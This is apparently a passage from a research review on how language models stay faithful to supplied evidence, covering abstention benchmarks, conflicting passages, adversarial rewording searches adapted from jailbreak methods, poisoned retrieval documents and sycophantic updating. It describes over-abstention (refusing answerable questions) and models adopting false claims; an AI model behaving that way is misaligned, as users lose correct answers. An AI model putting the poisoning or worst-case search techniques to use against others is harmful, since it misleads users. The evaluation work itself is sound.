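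The paired passages in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* show whether a model changes its behaviour when the answer disappears. The study tested 39 open models on 3,344 pairs. For questions that need several facts, the researchers replaced one supporting fact with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed or blurred the key information, and two postgraduate students checked the result. The study counts two kinds of error:

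$$\text{over-answering} = \Pr[\text{model answers} \mid \text{information missing}]$$

$$\text{over-abstention} = \Pr[\text{model abstains} \mid \text{information present}]$$

A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly from the complete passage and abstains on the incomplete one. The large majority of the models over-answered more than they over-abstained. These are the results for some of the newer ones, averaged over four subsets. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote out its working before it replied:

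| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning and Olmo-3-7B pass about the same share of pairs but fail in opposite ways. Qwen rarely abstains when the passage contains the answer, but it answers more than half the time when the passage is incomplete and it should abstain. Olmo abstains on nearly half of the passages that contain the answer. Qwen would therefore have scored much higher than Olmo on a test with only complete passages, but lower on one with only incomplete passages.

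Gemma-4-31B answers 76.5% of the complete passages correctly and abstains on 77.0% of the incomplete ones. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right in about 59% of the pairs, which is close to its actual pass rate of 57.6%. The gap between the pass rate and the separate scores is therefore not a sign of an additional fault.

Some of the over-answering comes from stored knowledge. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer supported it, and larger models in most families did so more often. The study also suggests that training is partly responsible, because developers often reward correct answers and treat abstaining as an error. Guessing can then only improve a model's expected reward, so models learn to guess.

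Ten of the twelve Qwen models the study tested over-answered more with reasoning than without it. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B answered 79.1% of the questions missing one of several necessary facts, compared with 54.5% of those based on a single SQuAD passage. When only one fact is missing, a model that works through the problem may fill it in from memory.

By contrast, Ming and colleagues had found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved abstention, although the best model still reached only 71.8%. But they asked for a brief answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have informed the answer. They also accepted any reply that mentioned the right word. A longer reply is more likely to include it, which may explain some of the improvement.

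The same study of paired passages shows why complete and incomplete passages should come from the same source. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on multi-fact questions with complete passages and single-passage questions with incomplete ones. The model then answered 63.4% of the incomplete multi-fact cases and abstained on 61.7% of the complete single-passage cases. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the passage. After training on both a complete and an incomplete passage for each question, these rates fell to 18.1% and 7.7%. A model that had learned only this shortcut would score highly on a test with the same mismatch.

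### When the model may use its own knowledge

A model should abstain when given an incomplete passage only if it doesn't know the answer or the prompt forbids it to use what it knows. FutureBench's main prompt allows the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. The benchmark's incomplete passages have the same length and news style as the others, and an automatic check ensures that they contain neither the true answer nor the planted one.

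For events before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5.3% of these passages. This is mostly reasonable, because it answered 78% of the same questions correctly with no passage, though the same abstention rate would be very poor in FaithEval. Results on the newer events are more informative because the models knew very little about them.

| Model | Abstained on incomplete passages | Correct with no passage | Remainder |
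|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9% | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.4% | 1.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.7% | 4.6% | 35.7% |
| o4-mini | 47.0% | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.0% | 4.8% | 68.2% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. It roughly estimates how often a model gave an answer that neither the passage nor its memory supported. The estimate may be too high, because Lai and Huang check only for the answer's wording, and a passage can imply an answer without naming it. But GPT-4.1-mini's figure is so large that such cases probably don't explain most of it.

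These results also help explain why models adopt so many planted answers about recent events. A model that often answers when the passage contains no answer is unlikely to abstain when the passage contains a false one. GPT-4.1-mini, which abstained least, also adopted the largest share of planted answers about the newer events (94.1%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which abstained most, adopted the smallest (71.6%).

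### Passages that disagree

In each of FaithEval's 1,500 inconsistent cases, the model receives the original passage and an altered copy that supports a different answer. In one case, the two passages give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The prompt instructs the model to answer "conflict" if the text contains conflicting information or several answers. Ming and colleagues took 150 cases from each of the ten question sets and had human annotators check every case.

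The results differ sharply from those for missing answers. Both columns count only the exact word that the prompt requested:

| Model | Said "unknown" when the answer was missing | Said "conflict" when the passages disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% |
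| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Gemma-2-27B was better than GPT-4 Turbo at recognising a missing answer but far worse at noticing a disagreement between answers. To abstain, a model has to reject every near-answer in the passage and any answer it remembers, whereas to notice a disagreement it has to keep reading after it finds a good answer, find another and compare them. A model that stops at the first good answer can pass every test of finding an answer without ever reporting a conflict.

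Misreading the individual passages doesn't explain the low scores. Command R, a smaller relative of Command R+, answered 81% of the questions correctly from the original passage alone and 88% from the altered one alone. When given both, it reported a conflict in only 44.3% of cases.

The test is somewhat artificial because the altered copies closely resemble the originals, while real sources that disagree usually also differ in wording, date and other ways. When two passages are nearly identical, the changed words might stand out, or the model might treat the second passage as a repeat of the first. So the scores may not reflect how a model handles a search that returns, for example, two news reports with different casualty figures.

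As a control, Ming and colleagues gave the two best models the same instruction with ordinary passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. The drops are small, so the models can't have earned their high scores by answering "conflict" indiscriminately. But in most searches the documents agree on the answer, and the instruction would then lower accuracy somewhat without any benefit.

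FaithEval also includes about 1,000 school science questions with passages that argue for a false answer, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic. GPT-4o ranked second of the 18 models at reporting conflicts between passages but second to last on these questions. It answered 96.3% correctly without a passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when it had one. To do well on these questions, it had to give answers that probably contradicted what it had learned in training, which it didn't have to do to report that two passages disagreed.

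### Removing or contradicting a rule

Evidence can also be a set of rules from which the model has to work out the answer. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, tested this with logic puzzles made of facts, if-then rules and yes-or-no questions. They removed either a redundant rule, which should not change the answer, or an essential one, which breaks the chain of deductions. In another version, they added a fact that contradicts the others.

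Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, solved all of the original puzzles and still solved them all when a redundant rule was removed. They solved only 25% to 29.5% when an essential rule was missing, and none when the facts were contradictory. They seem to have kept giving the answers that the complete, consistent puzzles would have supported.

The score of zero is partly due to the marking scheme. Bao and colleagues decided that contradictory facts make any deduction invalid, so the correct answer to every question in such a puzzle is "false". A puzzle counts as solved only if all of its answers are right, so a model that repeats its original answers fails if even one of them was "true". The convention is also debatable, because many people would still answer "true" about a fact that the puzzle states outright if the contradiction concerns something else.

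GPT-4o gave the required answer to 56.0% of the questions in the contradictory puzzles, but this figure can't be compared with the zeros because it counts single questions rather than whole puzzles. With four questions per puzzle, GPT-4o would get about 10% of whole puzzles right if its errors were unrelated. The errors are probably related, so the true figure may well be higher. Some of the "false" answers may also have been "false" in the original puzzle, in which case they don't show that GPT-4o noticed the contradiction.

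GPT-4o's written reasoning is better evidence of what went wrong than its final answers are. In one puzzle, the premises are that A is true, A implies B, and B is false. GPT-4o often noticed the inconsistency while checking the facts, but then concluded that B must be true because A is true and implies it. A test that grades only the final answer can't distinguish this failure from a failure to notice the contradiction.

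GPT-4o scored 81.8% on puzzles with the essential rule removed and 78.9% on the originals. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 58.0% on the originals to 36.0% with the rule removed.

Bao and colleagues also trained models to check the facts before making deductions. One stage of this training was meant to make a model respond in the same way to rules that differ in wording but not in logic. It raised accuracy on reworded rules from 74.1% to 99.9%, but it also made the model less responsive to changes that should have altered its answers, much like the overstable reading programs of 2017. The model's score for detecting such changes fell from 1.0 to 0.47.

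The final training stage rewarded the model for agreeing with a program that solves each puzzle correctly. This reward favours keeping the same answer when only the wording changes and updating it when the logic changes. After this stage, the model solved all of the original, incomplete and contradictory puzzles. But those puzzles came from the same template as the training examples, so the result is weak evidence that the model would notice a missing or contradictory clause in a real contract.

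## Rewording the question while the evidence stays fixed

A tester can also leave the evidence alone and change the question. With the Athens passage, the user might ask when Athens "emerged as the wealthiest Greek city state" or when it "became the richest" of them. A model that answers from the passage should give the same date both times. If it gets only one version right, the passage did not cause the error, and the correct answer shows that the model can find the date.

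Answer swapping and context enriching are scripted alterations, in which the tester edits each case by a fixed procedure and records the model's reply. Such a test estimates how often the model fails on a typical alteration. A worst-case search looks for any permitted alteration that makes the model fail. A program tries many alterations, checks the model's response to each, and keeps those that worsen its answers most.

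These two measurements can give very different figures for the same model. Suppose that every acceptable rewording of a question has a separate chance *p* of producing a wrong answer. The chance that at least one of *K* rewordings does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing on each rewording of a question, it fails on at least one of five rewordings 41% of the time and at least one of thirty 96% of the time. Real failures cluster on the harder questions, so the actual rise is smaller, but it can still be large. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the best and worst phrasings of the same requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% on the worst phrasings, 45 percentage points below its score on the best.

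The worst case matters to anyone who runs a popular service, because among millions of users someone will eventually use the bad phrasing. It is much less useful for predicting what any one user will experience.

### What counts as the same question

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied worst-case search to questions about supplied documents. They call an answer that the document doesn't support an "intrinsic hallucination". Their search changes the question *q* into *q′* but always supplies the same evidence *c*, so a failure can't come from a search engine that returned different documents. The problem is to find

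$$q^{*} \in \arg\max_{q' \in A(q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid q', c)}\big[H(q', c, y)\big]$$

Here *y* is a reply that the model may give to *q′* and *c*, and *H* is a score that rises as the reply departs from the evidence. The search looks for the rewording with the highest average score. *A*(*q*) is the set of permitted rewordings:

$$A(q) = \{\, q' : q \Rightarrow q' \ \text{and} \ q' \Rightarrow q \,\}$$

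The arrows stand for entailment, which normally holds between statements. Roughly, one question entails another if a full answer to the first also answers the second. The entailment has to hold in both directions. "When did Athens become the wealthiest Greek city state?" entails "In which century did Athens become the wealthiest Greek city state?", because "the late 6th century BCE" answers both. The second question doesn't entail the first, because "the 6th century BCE" leaves out which part of the century it was. A tester who allowed one-way entailment could record an error when the model had only answered a vaguer question.

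A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decides whether two questions are equivalent. Searches that edit single words would be too slow if they called the judge for every candidate, so they use a faster similarity measure and call the judge only at the end.

The final check can greatly lower the measured success rate. Sharma and colleagues ran one word-editing search on two small models with looser and stricter similarity limits. At the four loosest settings, the search found an apparently successful attack on every question. The judge then rejected most of the rewordings because they had changed the question's meaning, and the success rate dropped to between 0% and 15%.

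### Ways of searching

Most of the search methods come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Sharma and colleagues kept the methods, changed the search goals and added the equivalence requirement.

| Method | Change to the question | Access to the model | Goal of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Replaces single words | Gradients | The reply "Unable to answer" |
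| AutoDAN | Replaces words with synonyms | Output probabilities | The reply "Unable to answer" |
| SECA, grey-box | Another model rewrites the question | Output probabilities | The reply "Unable to answer" |
| SECA, black-box | Another model rewrites the question | Text only | A reply that a judge marks as unfaithful |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the question | Text only | A reply that a judge marks as unfaithful |

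A sixth method, SRA, keeps the wording and adds up to three tokens (words or fragments of words) at the end. Sharma and colleagues count this as equivalent because the addition carries no information, but they warn that the results aren't strictly comparable with those of the other methods.

The study tested ten models on three question sets. Five were open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and five were commercial or hosted models that the searches could access only through text. The first set uses FaithEval's passages that argue for a false answer, but with open questions instead of multiple choice. The other two are FailSafeQA, which has questions about long company filings, and ANAH-v2, which has questions about events, places and people. The study reports 100 examples in each sample, but every accuracy figure for the five commercial or hosted models is a multiple of two percentage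 points, which suggests that these figures are based on 50 examples.

### How far faithfulness fell

The black-box version of SECA was the most effective overall against the hosted models. The table gives the share of faithful answers on FaithEval before and after the search, and the attack success rate on all three sets. An attack counts as a success here only if the rewording also passes the equivalence check.

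| Model | FaithEval, before | FaithEval, after | Success, FaithEval | Success, FailSafeQA | Success, ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 70.3% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 57.1% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 56.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 42% | 52.3% | 25.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 46.7% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

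The study's main result is GPT-5-mini's drop of 50 points. With 50 examples, the true figure after the search could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%, but even 35% is less than half the model's starting figure.

The size of the drop depended on the question set. On ANAH-v2, where the passages are shorter and the questions easier, all five models were fully faithful before the search, and four of them still answered at least three quarters of the questions faithfully afterwards. A model that follows one of FaithEval's false passages is already going against its memory, so a small change in wording may be enough to make it return to the answer it remembers. Four of the five models were much less stable under that kind of conflict than on ordinary documents, and most documents that people supply don't contradict basic facts, as a passage arguing that wood is magnetic does.

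GCG and AutoDAN, which replace single words, succeeded in at most 27% and 11% of cases respectively on the open models, and both often scored zero. The grey-box version of SECA, which rewrites whole questions, succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases. The questions from GCG and AutoDAN also read badly. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, reached 13,379 for GCG on one set, compared with at most 278 for PAIR. One of GCG's successful questions includes the phrase "the total number per share of common stock AS of March 29, 2019", which few users would type.

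Larger models weren't consistently more resistant to attack. Among the Llama models on FaithEval, grey-box SECA succeeded in 35% of cases against the 1-billion-parameter model, 59% against the 3-billion model and 61% against the 8-billion model, although the two larger models were somewhat more faithful before the search.

### What went wrong in the replies

Some failures are clear. When asked for the original purpose of a warehouse in Duisburg, Gemma 3 1B answered that it was a granary. When asked for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the same building, it answered that the aim was to transform the construction of concrete silos, which the passage describes as a result, not the purpose. Other cases are less clear. GPT-5-nano named five subsidiaries when asked to list all those that Citizens & Northern Corporation mentions in a filing, but only three when asked what the company's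 "subsidiary companies" were. The filing describes the missing two as subsidiaries that the company's bank set up, so the shorter list is a defensible answer to the new wording.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into five types, with more than one allowed per reply. These are the shares for three of the searches:

| Type of failure | SECA, grey-box | SECA, black-box | PAIR, black-box |
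|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains or hedges | 56.4% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| Invents unsupported content | 5.9% | 10.7% | 19.6% |
| Misreads the passage | 21.3% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Draws an invalid inference | 17.6% | 28.7% | 35.5% |
| Doesn't do the task | 12.2% | 8.0% | 13.1% |

The grey-box search targets the response "Unable to answer", so predictably more than half of its failures are abstentions. Abstaining is a fault when the passage contains the answer, but it differs from making something up, so "hallucination" is an odd name for it. The judge's instructions add to the confusion because they allow a good answer to say that the context is insufficient, and none of their five criteria directly covers a model that declines when it shouldn't.

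The black-box figures are better evidence of misreading, because those searches had no such target. But the five shares for black-box SECA add up to 80.8%, so at least 19% of its recorded failures fit none of the types, and some of those may not have been failures.

SRA had the highest success rate in 12 of 15 comparisons with grey-box SECA, and its examples suggest why. In one, the search added the letter "A" after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. Llama-3.2-1B then wrote the remaining options of a multiple-choice question and picked a wrong one. The added "A" gives no information about earthquakes, but it resembles the start of an answer list in the exam papers a model is trained on. The weakness is real but has little to do with how people phrase questions.

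### Were the questions really equivalent?

Several of the study's examples don't meet its definition. The original earthquake question asks for the "initial suspected cause", which the passage gives as the Yangsan Fault. A successful rewording asks for the "leading theory". The passage adds that one agency later blamed a different fault and that another institute disagreed, so the initial suspicion and the leading theory may not be the same. MiniMax-M2.1 gave a defensible reply to the reworded question when it said it couldn't answer.

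In another case, the original question asks for Hercules Capital's competitors, and the filing lists types of institution, such as venture debt funds. The reworded question asks which "companies" compete with it and "belong to the same industry". This adds a condition and seems to require company names, which the quoted part of the filing doesn't give. Qwen3-4B abstained, and the study counted this as a success.

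Two people checked the judges on 150 examples. Both agreed strongly with the judge on unfaithfulness (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86). They agreed with it less on equivalence (0.68 and 0.64), where their agreement with each other was no higher (0.63). Equivalence therefore seems hard to judge, even for people with written criteria.

Judge errors could considerably affect the success rates. When the judge accepted a rewording, the annotators agreed 82% and 89% of the time. When it marked a reply as unfaithful, they agreed 75% and 87% of the time. A successful attack needs both verdicts to be right. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the annotators would have upheld about 61% and 78% of the successes, which would lower GPT-5-mini's success rate from 70% to somewhere between 43% and 55%. This correction is rough because the sample mixes models and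 methods, and the judge also rejected some rewordings that the annotators accepted. But a search makes such errors more likely than a scripted test does, because it tries many candidates and keeps the ones that pass, including those the judge passed by mistake.

### How much is due to chance

Any procedure that makes many attempts and reports the worst needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, the work from which two of the searches come, supply one. They used no documents. Their test has 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style set, all of which the models under test could answer correctly. The search solves

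$$\max_{x} \; \log P(y^{*} \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}(x, x_0) = 1, \; x \in X$$

where *x*₀ is the original question, *x* the rewording and *y*\* the most likely wrong option. SE equals 1 if a checking model finds the two questions equivalent, and *X* contains only questions written by another language model, which keeps them readable. In one example "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" becomes "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" The model answers 12 to the first and 8 to the second, with a nonsensical calculation to match.

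Liang and colleagues gave the models 30 tries at each reworded question and, for comparison, 30 tries at the original. They counted a question as failed if at least one try produced a wrong option with a faulty explanation. On a subset of 218 questions the results were:

| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

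For the two Llama models, more than half of the failure rate appears without any rewording. They sometimes get a question wrong that they usually get right, and 30 tries often include at least one such error. Rewording still adds 18 to 32 percentage points, and for stronger models it accounts for nearly all of the failure rate. When asked each question once, GPT-4o-mini failed on almost none of the original mathematics questions but on 27% of the reworded ones.

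SECA's equivalence figures deserve the same caution as the later study's. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero, but they measured it with the same kind of checker that had filtered the questions. One human annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the checker had accepted, and another rejected 32%.

Sharma and colleagues have no such baseline. They neither repeated the original questions nor tried random paraphrases. They had the models always choose the most probable next token, which should make repeated replies nearly identical, but it may not have done so for the hosted models. The success rates of PAIR and SECA against Gemini on FaithEval imply different numbers of faithful answers to the same original questions, so some replies seem to have changed between runs. Noise of that size can't explain a drop of 50 points. The lack of random paraphrases is a bigger gap, because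 without them nobody can tell whether the search found rare, damaging wordings or a sizable share of ordinary ones would have done as much harm.

The nearest thing to that control comes from a study without documents. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors, and compared it with models that had no such training. They counted only questions that the model under test had first answered correctly, and only paraphrases that kept the meaning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, these are the error rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

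| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Kept the meaning | Error after one paraphrase | Error on the worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained to cause errors | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Training the paraphraser raised the error rate by 15 points, but much of the rise came from more of its paraphrases keeping the original meaning and therefore counting. Dividing the third column by the second gives a rough error rate per valid paraphrase, which is 47% before training and 52% after. DeepSeek-V3, with no training for the task, also reaches 52%. So for this model, optimising the paraphraser mattered much less than taking the worst of five paraphrases. The control is imperfect because the prompt told all three paraphrasers to use confusing constructions, such as double negatives and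 nested clauses, so none of them wrote like a person who simply wanted an answer.

### What an ordinary user would see

Stronger models handle a single awkward paraphrase much better. In the same study, GPT-5 missed 6% to 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly after one paraphrase, depending on the question set, and 15% to 26% on the worst of five paraphrases. Supplying a passage that contains the answer should lower these rates, but Yu, Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

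Plain paraphrases change some answers even when the documents stay fixed. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of each question with identical documents. A judge model scored agreement between the answers at 88.5% on TriviaQA and 69.7% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. When the search engine ran separately for each version, agreement fell to 77.8% and 48.2%. These figures measure consistency rather than faithfulness to the documents, since two different answers may both be wrong or both acceptable. Still, the MuSiQue results show that the model's answers vary with wording even without variation from the search engine.

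Human rewording also lowers accuracy. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had twelve people rewrite 600 questions, twice each. They tested systems that decide when to retrieve documents. With one such system, QwQ-32B's accuracy on a set of multi-step questions was 59.2% with the original wording, 43.4% with the human rewrites and 45.8% with spelling errors. The human rewrites are the most realistic rewordings, but the drop can't be attributed to how the model reads, since a reworded question may also lead the system to retrieve different documents or none.

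Ordinary paraphrases seem to matter less for comparing models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025) paraphrased the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' rankings stayed fairly stable.

The 22% for GPT-5-mini is therefore best read as an estimate of how badly the model can do on passages that contradict its knowledge. The estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic because of the errors in judging, but it may also be too optimistic, because a longer search could find worse wordings. It is also weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Sharma and colleagues describe their models as smaller ones that don't reason at length, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

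### Documents written to mislead

Research on poisoned documents uses much of the same vocabulary for a different purpose. There the question stays fixed, and an attacker slips a document into the collection that a retrieval system searches. In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and the attack succeeds only if that answer appears in the reply. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants fluent replies that commit to nothing, so that users blame gaps in the collection. Both attackers want to control what the user reads, and they can do that without knowing why the attack worked. A diagnostic tester is trying to find out why the model's reply changes, and so keeps the original case, changes one thing and compares the two replies. A model that repeats a poisoned document's claim has been fooled by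 the attacker but would pass a grounding test.

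## How instructions and earlier turns change the result

Even when the passage and question stay the same, the rest of the prompt can decide whether a model passes. Lai and Huang gave o4-mini the false passage in which Joe Biden picks Julian Castro as health secretary. The model correctly answered Xavier Becerra when told to give the answer it believed, but answered "Castro" when told to check the passage and use it as the main source. The first reply would pass a resistance test and fail a grounding test, and the second would do the reverse.

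### After the model has given its own answer

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how much an earlier answer matters. The study put 450 PopQA questions to five models, in three equal groups according to how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one sentence asserting a false answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed the film.)

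In the first version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. The second version added "You said", followed by the answer that the model had given closed-book. The third was a real two-turn conversation, in which the closed-book answer appeared as the model's own previous reply and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer:

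| Model | Sentence alone | "You said" | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said barely changed how often it adopted the new source's answer, but putting the same words in its own turn lowered adoption by 14 points. Some of that drop may come from the phrase "New source disagrees", which makes the conflict explicit and appears only in the two-turn version. DeepSeek's drop in adoption overstates how often it kept its first answer, since about a quarter of its two-turn replies gave neither that answer nor the new source's.

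The earlier turn mattered most for well-known facts. With it, Claude adopted 95.3% of the false answers about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5's figures were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The study's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, which contradicts its results.) When given the sentence without the earlier turn, both models adopted 98.7% of the false answers even about the most-viewed subjects, so testing only that version would have hidden the effect of memory completely.

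The study gives the model only a single sentence with no source or argument, which leaves it little to weigh. The false answers are drawn at random from the right category, so they can be implausible, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Replies are scored by matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames and might count a reply that names the false answer only to reject it. The study also has a single author and uses only one reply per question and condition.

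### When the new evidence is true

Keeping an earlier answer helps when a model is shown a false sentence but hurts when the new evidence is right. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the second case with four open models and hard questions that require several documents. They kept the questions that a model had answered wrongly without any documents, and gave it up to 3,000 words of text containing the right answer. In one condition, the conversation also included the model's wrong answer as an earlier reply, in the form "The answer is [answer]".

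For three of the models (Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss), this earlier reply changed accuracy by two points or less. Accuracy for the fourth, Nemotron 3 Nano, fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% and gpt-oss's fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, while gpt-oss abstained more often than it agreed. Some of those abstentions may be refusals to confirm the claim, which would be reasonable if the model had then given the right answer.

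An earlier answer can also make a model less likely to abstain when evidence is missing. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, a confident wrong reply earlier in the conversation lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. Gemma abstained in 383 cases without that reply, and it repeated the wrong answer in 160 of them when the reply was included.

The apparent source of the evidence also matters. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a note supporting the right answer after the models had answered wrongly. They presented the note either as "a reference note" or as the user's own claim, introduced with "I think". Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its errors on average with the reference note and 53.9% with the user's claim. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53.7% and 40.0%. Training the models to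 resist users who push back without evidence often made them worse at accepting real corrections.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) found in 22 open models that a yes-or-no answer about a subject shifts the next answer about the same subject, even when the question is different. Testers should therefore start a new conversation for each case, unless the earlier turns are part of what they want to test.

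### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata also tested direct instructions, using 100 PopQA questions with the same kind of false sentence. The choice of instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study. When instructed to use only the document, all five models had an adoption rate of 100%. With an instruction to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

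These percentages appear to leave out replies that matched neither the false answer nor the remembered one. The study's breakdown by popularity suggests that, under the own-knowledge prompt, about 18 of GPT-5.5's 100 replies were left out, 34 of Claude's and 49 of Gemini's. When every reply is counted, the models adopted the false answer 5% to 63% of the time. They still adopted it much less often, but the figures don't show that they gave the right answer instead.

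Instructions have less control over models in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which places the same conflict in several tasks. The study first found questions that a model answered consistently. It then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, plausibly contradicted it or implausibly contradicted it. In one task, the model had to answer only from the passage, and in another it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief.

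GPT-5.2 used the passage even when told to ignore it. On this own-belief task, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. It also apparently used its memory when told to rely on the passage. On this passage-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its view.

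The tests differ, as do the models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues supply whole passages, and their own-belief prompt contains no warning of errors. They take questions from datasets in which real sources disagree, such as whether most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai work in fishing or in fields such as IT and medicine. A model that changes its answer about Kodimunai has not followed the prompt, but the new answer may be as defensible as the old one.

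More forceful wording doesn't reliably improve scores. Sun and colleagues compared prompts that began "Try to answer based on" with ones that began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The forceful version raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.7% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage raised Mistral-7B's score on the passage-only task from 28.5% to 42.2% but lowered it on the own-belief task from 18.4% to 6.4%, so a tester who ran only the first task would have missed the decline.

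### Asking the model to check the passage

Developers who worry about bad documents often ask the model to check them. Lai and Huang compared their main prompt, which favours the model's own belief, with a prompt that adds a check. The checking prompt asks whether the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent, and makes the passage the "primary basis" for the decision. These are the results for events before the models' training cutoffs:

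| Model | False answers adopted, main prompt | False answers adopted, checking prompt | Correct with true passage, main prompt | Correct with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

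The checking prompt made every model worse on both measures. Of the two best models, o4-mini resisted false passages better than GPT-5.1 with the main prompt but worse than GPT-5.1 with the checking prompt.

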